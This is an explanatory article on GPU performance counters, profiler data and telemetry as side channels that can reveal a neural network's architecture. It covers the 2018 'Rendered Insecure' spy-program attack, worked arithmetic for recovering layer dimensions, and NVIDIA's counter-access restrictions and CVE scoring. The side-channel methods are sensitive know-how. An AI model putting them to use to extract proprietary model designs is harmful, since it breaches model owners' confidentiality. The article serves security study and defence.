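# GPU performance counters and profiler data as side channels that reveal neural network architecture

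## How a GPU runs a neural network and what its counters record

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that performs thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Most large neural networks run on GPUs because running a network consists mostly of multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. GPUs have built-in performance counters, which are hardware registers that count events such as memory reads, cache misses and instructions issued. Developers read these counters to find out why a program is slow, but the same readings can help an outsider work out a network's secret design. Used this way, the counters are a side channel, a by-product of computation from which an observer can infer information that nobody meant to reveal.

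A network's owner might want to protect its architecture and its weights. The architecture is the types, order, connections and dimensions of the network's layers. Each layer is a step of the calculation that takes in one list of numbers and puts out another. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that the network learned in training, and the architecture produces nothing useful without them. Hyperparameters are the choices designers make, including the dimensions and training settings such as the batch size, which is the number of examples the network handles at once. Since 2018 researchers have recovered architectures, in whole or in part, from counters, timings, power readings and data traffic. Such readings usually don't reveal the weights, largely because of how the arithmetic in each layer works.

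### From a line of code to the memory chips

In a fully connected layer, every input number contributes to every output number. A developer writes the layer as one line in a framework such as PyTorch, which runs on the CPU, the computer's main processor. PyTorch passes the matrices and their dimensions to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of matrix routines. According to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, a heuristic in cuBLAS then selects one of several predefined ways to divide the work. cuBLAS launches the chosen routine on the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on its chips.

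A program launched on the GPU in this way is called a kernel. One layer may need several kernels, and one kernel may do the work of several layers. Launching a kernel starts many threads, often millions, grouped into blocks of equal size, as NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, a chapter of the CUDA guide, describes. Each block runs on one streaming multiprocessor (SM), a unit with its own arithmetic circuits and a small, fast memory. The SM executes the threads in groups of 32 called warps. The A100, a data-centre GPU, has 108 SMs, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*. In a matrix multiplication, each block computes one rectangular tile of the output.

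The weights are stored in the GPU's main memory, or DRAM, which holds 80 GB on that version of the A100. When a thread needs a weight, the SM checks its own L1 cache, then the larger L2 cache that all the SMs share (40 MB on the A100), and finally DRAM. A cache lookup is a hit if the data is there and a miss if it isn't. The L2 cache and DRAM matter most for spying because programs share them, so one program's traffic can displace or delay another's. The order of the kernels also matters, and in a simple network it matches the order of the layers, because a layer can't start until it has the previous layer's output.

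### What the counters and tools record

*Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) sorts the counters on NVIDIA GPUs into five groups. Memory counters cover DRAM reads and writes and traffic through the L2 cache. Instruction counters record the number of integer, floating-point, load and store instructions, and why warps had to wait. A third group measures how busy the functional units are, such as the circuits for single-precision arithmetic or for special functions like sines. The other two groups cover cache hit rates and the texture hardware, which was designed for graphics but which other programs can also use to read data.

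Programs read these counters through CUPTI, the CUDA Profiling Tools Interface. A profiler is a developer tool, such as NVIDIA's nvprof or the newer Nsight family, that collects and displays the readings. NVIDIA's *CUPTI* distinguishes tracing, which collects timestamps for kernel launches, memory copies and calls from the CPU, from profiling in a narrower sense, which collects counter values for a kernel or a set of kernels. Profiling can take several runs because the chip can collect only a limited number of counters at once. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, Nsight Compute works around this limit by replaying a kernel, and before each new pass it restores the memory that the kernel changed. An observer who controls the victim program can do the same and collect many counters, but one who only watches another user's program is limited to the counters collected in a single pass.

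The form of the record also affects what an observer can infer. A trace lists events in time order, so the sequence of kernels may show the sequence of layers. A summary profile gives only totals and averages for a whole run. *EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) prints part of a summary profile of GoogleNet, an image classifier, processing ten inputs in turn on a Quadro RTX 8000 GPU. One convolution kernel ran 370 times and took a total of 12.80 milliseconds, about 44% of the GPU time. A batch-normalisation kernel, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, ran 570 times. Even without the order of events, dividing 570 by the ten inputs shows that the network performs that operation 57 times per input.

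The same profile contains clock speed, temperature and power. These readings are telemetry, the coarse health and usage data that operators collect to run a machine or a fleet. Telemetry also includes memory in use and the share of time the chip is busy. In the GoogleNet run, power draw ranged from 31 to 72 watts and temperature from 44 to 46 degrees. The tool took 131 power samples during a run with well over a thousand kernel launches, which is too few to track individual kernels.

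### One layer in numbers

An idealised example shows how much a few totals can reveal. Suppose that a language model processes 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of 4,096 numbers. A fully connected layer turns each list into one of 11,008 numbers. NVIDIA defines such a layer by its batch size, number of inputs and number of outputs, which here are M = 32, K = 4,096 and N = 11,008. The GPU multiplies an M × K matrix of token lists by a K × N matrix of weights.

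Each of the M × N output numbers is a sum of K products, and each product costs one multiplication and one addition. With 16-bit numbers, every value takes up two bytes. If the kernel reads each input once and writes each output once, the totals are these:

| Quantity | Formula | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | 2 × M × K × N | 2,885,681,152 |
| Bytes of weights read | 2 × K × N | 90,177,536 |
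| Bytes of token data read | 2 × M × K | 262,144 |
| Bytes of output written | 2 × M × N | 704,512 |

An observer who has the totals can solve the formulas for K, N and M. Dividing the operations by the bytes written cancels M and N and leaves K = 2,885,681,152 / 704,512 = 4,096. The weight volume then gives N = 90,177,536 / (2 × 4,096) = 11,008, and the bytes written give M = 704,512 / (2 × 11,008) = 32. K and N belong to the architecture and stay the same from one request to the next, while M shows only how much text the model was processing.

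A real memory counter would show only the combined reads of weights and token data, 90,439,680 bytes, which equals 2 × K × (M + N). An observer who knows K can get M + N = 11,040 from the reads and M × N = 352,256 from the writes, so the two numbers must be 32 and 11,008. The observer cannot tell from these totals which is M and which is N, because a batch of 11,008 tokens entering a layer with 32 outputs would produce the same totals. The observer has to judge which assignment is more plausible, or wait for a request of a different length and see which number changes.

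Even without counters, the kernel's duration reveals some of this information. The A100's memory delivers at most 2,039 GB per second, so moving the 91.1 MB in the example takes at least 45 microseconds. The arithmetic takes only about 9 microseconds at the chip's peak rate of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the kernel's speed, so the running time grows with the size of the weight matrix.

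The four totals do not depend on the values of the weights, which appear nowhere in the formulas. Multiplying by 0.7, −3 or zero counts as one multiplication in each case. The matrix holds 45,088,768 weights of 16 bits each. If they were replaced with random numbers in the same format, the idealised kernel would still perform 2.89 billion operations, read 90.2 MB and write 704,512 bytes. An observer with perfect counts would therefore know the shape of the matrix but nothing about its contents, although some physical signals, such as power draw, do depend on the values.

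### Why real counts are less tidy

On a real chip, the totals differ from the formulas, sometimes by a lot, partly because of caches. The weights in the example do not fit into the A100's 40 MB L2 cache, so nearly all of them have to come from DRAM. The output is less than a megabyte and may stay in the cache until the next layer reads it, in which case a DRAM counter records few or no writes while the kernel runs. Repeated reads can increase traffic from the L2 cache. If the library divides the output into tiles 128 columns wide, 86 blocks each need the same 262,144 bytes of token data. The L2 cache may then deliver up to 22.5 MB in total, though DRAM supplied the data only once. The measured total therefore depends on which level of memory the observer can count. Some GPUs also compress data as it passes through the L2 cache, so the traffic may no longer correspond to the size of the matrix.

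Padding can mislead an observer more seriously. NVIDIA notes that every tile performs the same amount of arithmetic, even where it extends past the edge of the matrix. In one of the guide's examples, output dimensions slightly too large for the tiles require 0.39% more useful arithmetic than an exact fit, but the GPU executes 1.5 times as much. If cuBLAS handles the 32 tokens with tiles 64 rows high, half of each tile is wasted and the operation count doubles. An observer who divides as before then gets K = 8,192, N = 5,504 and M = 64. These dimensions are wrong, but they are reasonable for a layer and match the operation count, the weight volume and the bytes written. The observer could detect the error only from the amount of token data read. A layer of that shape would read 1,048,576 bytes of it instead of 262,144, a difference of less than 1% in the total bytes read.

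Tiling can also hide differences in matrix size from an observer who measures only running time. In another of NVIDIA's measurements, which forced tiles of 256 × 128, the running time stayed constant as one matrix dimension grew from 136 to 256, because the GPU ran the same number of tiles throughout. In practice, cuBLAS would often switch to narrower tiles, which reduces this effect, but the observer may not know which tiles the library picked.

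Fusion, the merging of several steps into one kernel, also changes the counts. A matrix kernel can add an earlier result to its output, a common step in modern networks known as a skip connection. In the example, the kernel would then read another 704,512 bytes, and a trace would show no separate kernel for the addition. Libraries also have more than one algorithm for the same layer. The GoogleNet profile lists a convolution kernel whose name contains "winograd", a method that needs fewer multiplications than the textbook formula. Someone who saw the operation count but not the kernel's name could mistake the layer for a smaller one.

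These distortions make exact algebra unreliable on real hardware, but they are largely regular. The same layer tends to produce similar readings when it runs with the same library on the same type of GPU. Most researchers have therefore recorded readings from many known networks and used them to train a classifier, a program that learns to match patterns to labels.

### Who takes the readings

A spy is a program without special privileges that runs on the same GPU as the program it watches, called the victim. Naghibijouybari and colleagues found that a program can read only the counters for its own kernels, but the victim still affects the spy's counters. For example, if the victim pushes the spy's data out of a cache, the spy's counters record a miss when it next reads that data. NVIDIA warns developers about the same contamination and advises them to profile on a GPU that no other process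 is using. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) found a more direct leak in NVLink, the connection between GPUs, where some counters add up the traffic of all programs using the link. An administrator can block ordinary users from reading counters, as NVIDIA's help page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* explains, but a spy can still time its own work.

What the spy can measure depends on how the two programs share the GPU. By default, NVIDIA GPUs use time slicing, in which programs take short turns. Kernels from separate programs cannot run at the same time under time slicing, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture* page on GPU sharing. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, describes how each program has the whole GPU to itself during its turn. The spy can still learn from how long it waits between turns and from how the victim changes the caches during that wait.

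The alternative is the Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets several programs run on one GPU simultaneously. This makes better use of the chip, since a small program leaves much of it idle during its turn. Kubernetes' guide *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service* recommends MPS for "cooperating workloads". Under MPS the spy and the victim compete directly for memory bandwidth and SMs, so the spy can measure its own slowdown as the victim gets busier. However, an MPS server normally accepts programs from only one user account at a time, and NVIDIA tells administrators to allow several users only where they can safely disregard isolation between them. An attack that relies on MPS therefore assumes either that the spy already runs under the victim's account or that somebody has relaxed the one-account limit.

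An administrator who runs the profiler on the victim can see the victim's own kernels directly, with their names, counts and durations, instead of inferring activity from disturbed caches. Administrators control the machine, but they may still need the profiler to learn a network's architecture. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues consider a company that sells its network as a compiled program, which customers run on their own computers. The customer has full rights there but can't see the source code or, if the model is well protected, the model itself.

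A physical observer measures the hardware from outside and may not need an account on the machine. The signals include power consumption, electromagnetic emissions and traffic on the bus, the set of wires that connects the CPU to the GPU. The observer must get close enough to attach a probe or place an antenna, which is easy with a device they have bought and hard with a server in somebody else's data centre.

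These positions are so unequal that results from one are weak evidence about the others. For example, a high score obtained with an administrator's profile does not show that another tenant on the same cloud GPU could achieve it.

### How researchers score the guesses

Attacks on architecture come in two main forms. In architecture prediction, the attacker identifies the victim's architecture from a candidate set of known models. In reconstruction, the attacker works out the layers without such a set. A correct prediction gives the exact architecture, but prediction only works if the network is in the candidate set. Reconstruction can be used on networks outside the set, but it often gets some layers or dimensions wrong.

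Accuracy, the share of all guesses that are correct, can make an attack look better than it is. If nine layers in ten are convolutions, a program that always answers "convolution" is 90% accurate even though it can't tell layer types apart. Researchers therefore often report precision and recall for each label. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases of that label that the attacker finds. Suppose 10 of 100 recordings come from GoogleNet, and the classifier labels 12 recordings as GoogleNet, 9 of them correctly. Its precision for GoogleNet is 9/12, or 75%, and its recall is 9/10, or 90%.

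The F1 score, which *Rendered Insecure* calls the F-measure, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is about 82% for GoogleNet in this example. The formula pulls the score towards the lower of the two values, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by naming GoogleNet every time or by naming it only when the case is obvious. Studies usually average the score over all labels. An average of 90% means much more with hundreds of similar candidates than with five very different ones, and it does not measure how the classifier would handle a network that was never on the list.

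## A spy program that read performance counters (2018)

In October 2018 four computer scientists at the University of California, Riverside presented *Rendered Insecure*, a paper describing a GPU program that spied on another GPU program as it trained a small neural network. The spy read only its own performance counters. From these readings the researchers inferred the number of neurons in the network's input layer, which is how many numbers the network takes in at once. They were right in about 86% of trials.

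Earlier attacks on GPUs had needed either control over when the victim ran or a cooperating program. Some researchers had recovered encryption keys by starting the victim's encryption kernel themselves and timing it. Others had built covert channels, in which two programs cooperate to pass a message that the system's rules forbid. In *Microarchitectural Attacks in Heterogeneous Systems*, Naghibijouybari, Mohammadian Koruyeh and Abu-Ghazaleh explain that the sender keeps a shared resource such as a cache busy to send a 1 and does nothing to send a 0, while the receiver times its own accesses to that resource. *Security of Graphics Processing Units (GPUs) in Heterogeneous Systems*, the dissertation of the 2018 paper's lead author, describes covert channels that carried over 4 million bits per second without errors. A spy program has no cooperating sender, so it must rely on whatever disturbance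 the victim happens to cause.

### How contention reaches the spy's counters

That disturbance comes from contention, or competition between programs for the same hardware. On a CPU, a spy can exploit contention by filling one small part of a cache with its own data, waiting, and checking whether the victim has pushed the data out. This shows roughly which addresses the victim used. Naghibijouybari and colleagues considered this impractical on a GPU, where thousands of threads share small caches and any of them could have caused a given cache miss.

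Another CPU method tries to detect which branch of an if-statement the victim took. This also works badly on a GPU, because the threads of a warp execute together. If some need one branch and some the other, the warp goes through both, and the difference the spy was looking for disappears. The researchers therefore stopped trying to follow individual memory accesses and used totals for a whole spy kernel.

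These totals change when a victim is active. If the victim displaces the spy's data from the L2 cache, the spy's counts of L2 misses and DRAM reads both rise. If the victim uses much of the memory bandwidth, the spy's requests take longer and its measured throughput falls. If the victim occupies the arithmetic circuits of an SM, the spy's warps wait for them, which raises the counter for issue stalls, a record of why warps could not proceed.

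The spy has to run on the same SMs as the victim, not just the same chip, to detect all these effects. The researchers used what they had learned about NVIDIA's scheduler from their covert channels to place at least one block of spy threads on every SM. Some of the spy's warps read from various parts of the caches while others kept the functional units busy.

### The victim and the recordings

The victim program came from Rodinia, a collection of performance tests for GPUs and similar hardware. Rodinia's *Back Propogation* describes a forward phase, which carries the inputs through the layers to an output, and a backward phase, which carries the error back and adjusts the weights. The code derives from an example for Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook on machine learning. In a version kept by the compiler project LLVM, the code fixes the network's size at 16 neurons in its single hidden layer and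 one output neuron.

With these constants, the size of the input layer determines nearly all of the work. Each input neuron has one weight for each of the 16 hidden neurons, so 64 inputs require 1,024 weights and 65,536 inputs require 1,048,576. At four bytes per weight, and ignoring a few extra values, the first network needs 4 KB and the second 4 MB. The Tesla K40, one of the GPUs the researchers tested their attacks on, has a 1.5 MB L2 cache. The smaller network would displace very little of a spy's data in that cache, but the larger one could displace all of it.

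Naghibijouybari and colleagues varied the input layer between these two sizes and recorded ten traces at each size. The spy launched several hundred short, consecutive kernels, enough to cover a complete run of the victim's kernel. It read a set of counters at the end of each spy kernel, and each trace consisted of the readings from 100 kernels.

A trace of this kind is a series of 100 values for each counter. The researchers reduced each series to a few statistics: the minimum, maximum, average, slope, standard deviation, skew and kurtosis. Skew measures how lopsided a set of values is, and kurtosis measures how much of its spread comes from a few extreme values. They then trained three standard classifiers on the results:

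- Nearest neighbours finds the three training traces most similar to the new one and takes a vote among their labels.
- Naive Bayes estimates how likely each statistic is for each label, treats the statistics as independent, and picks the label that fits best.
- A random forest, here with 100 decision trees, lets each tree choose a label and combines the choices.

The researchers scored the classifiers using ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the traces into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing.

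| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 88.6% | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| Random forest | 87.3% | 85.0% | 85.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 81.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Each size had ten traces, so average recall equals the share of all traces labelled correctly. Nearest neighbours therefore mislabelled about one trace in seven. Its lead over the random forest is too small to mean much, because the F-measures had standard deviations of 6.6 and 9.2 points.

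How impressive 86% is depends on the number of sizes, but the researchers give only the range. If each size was double the one before, there were 11 sizes and 110 traces, and a random guess would be right 9% of the time. The spy's readings clearly carried information about the victim. But with doubling, the classifier only had to distinguish sizes that differed by at least a factor of two. It could also only answer with a size from its training data, so its closest possible answers for a network with 3,000 inputs would have been 2,048 and 4,096.

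### Which counters revealed the size

Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2019) published an extended journal version of the work, *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs*. Its table of network results is identical, so it does not strengthen the evidence for the attack, but it gives more detail on how the classifiers worked. They ranked the statistics by information gain, which is how much knowing a statistic reduces the uncertainty about the label, and kept the best 20. They don't say whether they repeated the ranking in each round of cross-validation. If they ranked the statistics once, using all the traces, the test data influenced the choice and the scores may be slightly too high.

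The most informative counters were these:

| Counter | What it measures | Useful statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Device memory write transactions | Writes to DRAM | Skew, standard deviation, mean, kurtosis |
| DRAM sub-partition reads | Read requests sent to parts of the DRAM | Skew, kurtosis |
| Unified cache throughput | Bytes per second through the cache in each SM | Skew, standard deviation |
| Issue stalls | Times when warps had to wait | Skew, standard deviation |
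| L2 misses | Reads and writes not found in the L2 cache | Kurtosis |

Four of the five counters concern caches or memory, as the researchers had expected. They say the issue-stall counter is useful because it responds to contention for both functional units and memory.

More surprisingly, the average appears only once in the list, while skew appears four times, possibly because a larger network keeps the GPU busy for longer. Suppose that the victim raises an otherwise constant counter by a fixed amount whenever it is active. If the victim is active during 5 of the 100 spy kernels, the skew of the series is about 4.1. At 20 kernels it is 1.5, and at 50 it is zero. Doubling the amount changes none of these values, so in this simplified case skew measures how long the victim ran, regardless of how strongly it disturbed the spy. If skew mainly reflected running time in the real traces too, the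 spy was largely timing the victim.

### One number about a known program

The attack recovered the size of one layer, the input layer. The researchers already knew that the victim was Rodinia's back-propagation program, so they also knew the number and type of its layers and how they were connected. Identifying one of 11 sizes reveals at most 3.5 bits of information. The input size is also often the least secret dimension of a network, since anyone who sends it data has to know the format.

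The experiment recovered no weights and no unknown layer. The published measurements came from a GeForce GTX 745, a desktop graphics card, although the researchers confirmed the same vulnerabilities on the K40 and on a Titan V. Descriptions of the work have tended to claim more. The paper's introduction describes reconstructing "the internal structure of a neural network with high accuracy", and the dissertation uses almost the same words. Ober (2018), in the university's announcement, *New attacks on graphics processors endanger user privacy*, wrote that attackers could "break into cloud-based applications". UC Riverside's *Discovering new type of vulnerabilities affecting Graphical Processing Units* (2020) lists "recovering secret machine learning models on GPUs on the cloud" among the team's results.

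The best-known criticism of the 2018 attack comes from *DeepSniffer*, a 2020 paper by Hu, Liang and colleagues that presents a rival method for recovering whole sequences of layers. *DeepSniffer* objects that the 2018 attack requires prior knowledge of the victim and "merely infers the neuron number". It adds that nobody had shown how this number would help with a further attack, such as making the network misclassify images. It also wrongly describes the method as regression, which estimates a quantity on a continuous scale, when the 2018 team used classifiers. Regression would have been more useful, because it could have estimated sizes that were missing from the training data.

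The criticism is otherwise fair, and Naghibijouybari and colleagues largely concede it in the journal version. They call the attack a "proof of concept" and say they believe the same principles could extend to arbitrary models, but they report no experiment on a second network. Extending the attack would raise problems that the Rodinia program avoids. That program has one hidden layer and its own kernels, so the spy never had to find the boundaries between layers or allow for a library that switches routines as matrices grow. Still, contention did carry information about a network from one program to another, and Hu and colleagues themselves mention this kind of spy as one way to measure how long a victim's kernels run.

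### What the attack assumed

The attacker needed training traces from the same program with known input sizes, presumably recorded on the same type of GPU. A classifier trained this way can fail when conditions change. The team also built a classifier that identified websites as a browser drew them. In the journal version, one trained on full-screen windows fell below 10% precision at other window sizes, until the researchers added a step that estimated the size first. They report no comparable test for the network attack, such as using a different GPU or running a third program at the same time.

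The spy also had to run on the same GPU as the victim at the same time, which the researchers arranged with MPS. All three of their GPUs supported it. They did not address how a spy would get onto the victim's machine in a cloud, but cited earlier research on placing one customer's virtual machine next to another's. They also assumed that a cloud provider would relax MPS's one-account limit so that strangers could share a GPU.

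In the journal version, the researchers briefly consider a GPU that uses time slicing instead. They launched many very short spy kernels so that some would run between the victim's kernels. When the GPU switches from one program to the other, the next kernel performs worse, which shows mainly in its cache and memory readings. They observed that the spy's counters changed with the victim's parameters, but they give no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how much an attacker could learn this way.

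The spy also had to be able to read the counters, which took no special privileges in 2018 because ordinary users could run NVIDIA's profiling tools on their own programs. Naghibijouybari and colleagues suggested limiting how often or how precisely programs can take such readings, but tested these limits only on a function that reports free GPU memory, not on the counters. In response to their report, NVIDIA released a driver patch that lets administrators block ordinary users from reading the counters.

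## NVIDIA's restriction on the profiler and who keeps access

NVIDIA's first patch let administrators restrict access to the performance counters, but they had to find the setting and turn it on themselves. Later drivers turned it on by default, so ordinary users can no longer read the counters, though administrators and anyone they authorise still can. The restriction doesn't cover several other readings, one of which worked almost as well as the counters when the 2018 researchers used it to identify websites.

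### From disclosure to a default setting

Naghibijouybari and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA before the paper appeared. They also sent a draft to AMD and Intel so those companies could check their own GPUs. On 9 November 2018, three weeks after the conference, NVIDIA (2018) acknowledged the problem in a short notice, rated its severity at 2.2 out of 10 and promised a new driver.

Four days later the flaw was added to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's public catalogue of software flaws, as CVE-2018-6260. NIST's *CVE-2018-6260 Detail* (2018) gives NVIDIA's description of the flaw, which is that it "may allow access to application data processed on the GPU". The experiments did not show this much, since the spy never read the victim's data. NVIDIA adds that an attacker needs local access, meaning the ability to run a program on the machine. A web page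 would not have been enough in 2018, because Naghibijouybari and colleagues found that WebGL, the interface web pages use to access the GPU, exposed none of the readings they needed.

The setting that limits the counters to administrators first appeared on Linux. NVIDIA's *Linux, Solaris, and FreeBSD driver 410.93* announced it, but administrators had to turn it on themselves. The company's *Security Bulletin* (2019), dated 22 February, then listed fixed drivers for all of NVIDIA's main product lines, including version 419.17 for GeForce cards on Windows and 418.43 for Linux. Seven of the eight flaws in the bulletin were in the Windows drivers, had severity scores between 6.5 and 8.8, and needed only the update. The counter flaw had the lowest score and was the only one that affected Linux. It was also the only one for which NVIDIA warned that "more action is required" after installation.

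That step would have been easy to miss. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Patches Eight Security Vulnerabilities Across Most Product Lines* repeated NVIDIA's directions but described the flaw as not critical because nobody could exploit it remotely. In a forum thread, *Latest Nvidia Drivers Patch Security Vulnerabilities*, one Windows user replied that the menu option they needed did not appear on their computer. Foss's *Security Bulletin*, IBM's notice to its server customers a month later, named the drivers to install but left out the extra step, so a customer who followed it exactly would have left the counters open.

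NVIDIA then changed the default on Linux in the next release in the same series, according to NVIDIA's *Linux, Solaris, and FreeBSD driver 418.56*. Similarly, one update to the Windows driver for professional cards added a control-panel page for managing the counters, and the next changed its default setting. Some older systems got neither change. Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018) lists fixed packages for the 390 series of drivers, but Ubuntu's security team marked several older series as "ignored" because no updates were available for them.

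### Why one flaw has two scores

NVIDIA scored the flaw at 2.2, which counts as low. Many security databases show 5.5, or medium. Tenable's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018), for instance, gives 5.5 and credits the NVD as a source. Both numbers come from version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns the answers to a fixed set of questions into a score from 0 to 10. NVIDIA published its answers with the notice, and Ubuntu lists the ones behind the 5.5. They agree that the attacker needs local access and an ordinary account, and that the attack neither alters data nor stops the machine from working. They differ on three points:

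| Question | Answer behind 2.2 | Answer behind 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How complex is the attack? | High (0.44) | Low (0.77) |
| Does another person have to take part? | Yes (0.62) | No (0.85) |
| How much confidentiality is lost? | Low (0.22) | High (0.56) |

The numbers in brackets are the values CVSS assigns to each answer. For a flaw like this one, the score is the sum of impact and exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place. Impact is 6.42 times the confidentiality value. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.62 times the values for complexity and participation, where 8.22 is a constant, 0.55 is the value for local access and 0.62 is the value for an ordinary account.

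NVIDIA's answers give 1.41 + 0.76 = 2.18, which rounds up to 2.2. The other set gives 3.60 + 1.83 = 5.43, which rounds up to 5.5. Two-thirds of the gap comes from the confidentiality answer. If NVIDIA had changed only that answer, its score would have been 4.4.

NVIDIA's confidentiality rating seems more accurate for the attack on the neural network. CVSS reserves "high" for an attacker who obtains everything, or who obtains something whose disclosure does serious harm by itself, and this attacker learned only the size of one layer. Tenable's entry also lists a score of 2.1 under the older CVSS version 2, based on only a partial loss of confidentiality. But the same paper included an attack in which a CUDA program used the counters to identify which of 200 websites a browser was rendering, with 93% precision, and that would be a serious disclosure for some people.

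"High" complexity is also reasonable, since the spy had to run alongside the victim and the attacker needed training recordings. NVIDIA's answer about participation is harder to defend. The question is meant for attacks that require persuading somebody to do something, such as open a file, and the 2018 victim only had to run its own program. Changing that answer would only raise the score to 2.5.

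Neither score is specific to one machine. NVIDIA cautions that its assessment is an average over many systems. On a home computer with one user, there may be no other user to spy on. A server that runs unrelated users' programs on the same GPU is close to the situation the researchers considered.

### Who can read the counters now

The default is now the same almost everywhere: administrators can read the counters and other users can't. The ways of restoring access differ.

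| System | Default | What restores access for others |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | Administrators only | A right for a user or group, or a setting that opens the counters to everyone |
| Windows | Administrators only | A setting in the NVIDIA App, which only an administrator can change |
| Container | Follows the host machine | Opening access on the host, or starting the container with an administrative right |
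| Virtual GPU | Profiling off, tracing on | A setting for each virtual machine, made through the hypervisor |

On Linux, "administrator" originally meant the root account or a user with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a right that also covers many other administrative tasks. The only alternative given in NVIDIA's *Chapter 9. Known Issues*, part of the manual for an older Linux driver, was for an administrator to "accept the security risk" and open the counters to every user. Letting one engineer profile a program therefore meant either giving that engineer far more power than the task required or giving everyone access to the counters.

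NVIDIA has since let administrators grant access more selectively. Drivers from release R565 onwards also accept CAP_PERFMON, a Linux right for performance monitoring. Release R610 added three of NVIDIA's own rights, which an administrator can give to a single user or group. The first covers counters for a program's own work on the GPU, the second also covers counters for the whole device, and the third covers hardware tracing of the whole device. These rights apply to every GPU the user can already access and can't be limited to a particular one. NVIDIA plans to remove the old all-or-nothing setting, but for now, if that setting is open, every user has full access regardless of the new rights.

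The smallest of the three rights covers only the user's own program, but it would give the 2018 spy all the counter access it had then, because the spy needed only its own counters. An administrator who grants this right therefore has to trust the user as much as with the larger two, at least on a GPU that several people share.

Containers package a program with the software it needs. The host's setting for counter access applies inside them unless an administrator starts the container with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which gives the program much more than access to the counters. On NVIDIA's platforms for cars and embedded devices, a developer needs root access and has to enable profiling in the device's configuration and reinstall part of its system software.

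A virtual GPU is a share of a physical GPU that a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, assigns to one of them. According to NVIDIA's *4. Special Configurations*, a chapter of the CUPTI documentation, whoever runs the hypervisor must enable profiling separately for each machine, while tracing works by default. Operators rely on moving running machines between hosts for maintenance, but NVIDIA blocks this for machines with profiling enabled. Since release 15.2 of the virtual GPU software, a bug has also prevented CUDA profilers from collecting hardware metrics on virtual GPUs, and NVIDIA still listed it as open in February 2026. Tenants could regain access to the counters when NVIDIA fixes it.

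Developers without permission to read the counters lose some of their tools. NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference* lists CUPTI, Nsight Graphics and Nsight Compute as tools that need the counters. In *Cannot run profiling*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that Nsight Compute stopped with a permission error, while Nsight Systems, which records when events happen, still ran but showed only partial information.

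Cloud customers often have administrator rights on the machines they rent. *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users* (Kambli, March 2026), a guide from the cloud company Crusoe, explains how they can lift the restriction themselves. This is harmless if the customer has the whole GPU, because no other tenant's work affects the counters. The restriction therefore matters most on machines where several people have ordinary accounts, such as a university's computing cluster. It does not stop a customer from profiling a compiled model on their own computer.

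### What ordinary users can still read

NVIDIA restricts access to the performance counters and a related system for recording hardware events, but any CUDA program can still call the function that reports free GPU memory. Programs need this function to avoid requesting more memory than the GPU has. AMD provides equivalent functions.

In 2018, Naghibijouybari and colleagues could call the function about 16,000 times per second, often enough to see a browser reserve memory for individual images as it drew a page. From the size and timing of these changes in memory use, they identified the website with 90.4% accuracy among 200 candidates, compared with 93% for the attack that used counters. Restricting the counters therefore left open a way of spying on browsers that was nearly as accurate. The result does not directly apply to neural networks, because the researchers' experiment on networks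 used counters. Frameworks such as PyTorch also tend to reserve GPU memory in large pieces and reuse them, so the amount of free memory need not change from layer to layer.

Ordinary users can normally read basic telemetry too, including memory in use, utilisation, temperature and power draw, through the command-line tool nvidia-smi or NVML, the library behind it. NVIDIA offers both inside Linux and Windows virtual machines. The boundary between telemetry and counters is not always obvious. In its release notes *Version 418.197.02(Linux)/427.33(Windows)* (2021), NVIDIA's example of a reading that needs administrator rights is how busy the NVLink connections are. Researchers have since inferred information about models from power and temperature.

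Finally, a spy can time its own work without counters, and no permission setting can prevent this without breaking ordinary software.

### Fleet monitoring and confidential computing

Companies that run thousands of GPUs monitor the counters continuously with NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which reports how busy the SMs and the memory are and how much traffic crosses the links to other chips. NVIDIA describes these metrics as "interval averages, not a kernel trace", and they do not show which kernel produced a value. The matrix multiplication in the first section's example takes about 45 microseconds, so an average over one second would blend more than 20,000 kernels of that length. An operator could see from these averages that a tenant's job is limited by memory, but could not determine the dimensions of its layers.

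DCGM can also interfere with a profiler, because the hardware may not support both at once. NVIDIA provides a function that pauses DCGM's collection while a developer uses nvprof or Nsight. Alibaba Cloud's *Disable specific metric collection for GPU pods*, updated in September 2025, warns that the company's default monitoring takes exclusive control of some counters on several types of GPU, including the T4 and A10, and can make Nsight fail. A spy might fail for the same reason, but this is no real protection because Alibaba tells customers how to turn off the conflicting metrics.

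Confidential computing is meant to protect a program even from the people who run the machine. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, describe NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, as the first commercial GPU platform to offer it, with encrypted memory and isolated execution. They also note that GPUs have exposed their counters more openly than CPUs have. Encryption hides the values in a weight matrix but not the number of bytes that a kernel fetches, so access to the counters must be restricted separately.

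### Coarser readings instead of a ban

Naghibijouybari and colleagues accepted that removing the counters and the memory function would stop their attacks, but they thought it would harm developers too much. They looked instead for ways to make the readings less useful to a spy, and tried two on the memory function. One limited how often a program could call it. The other rounded its answer up to a multiple of a fixed amount, which hid small changes and the exact size of large ones.

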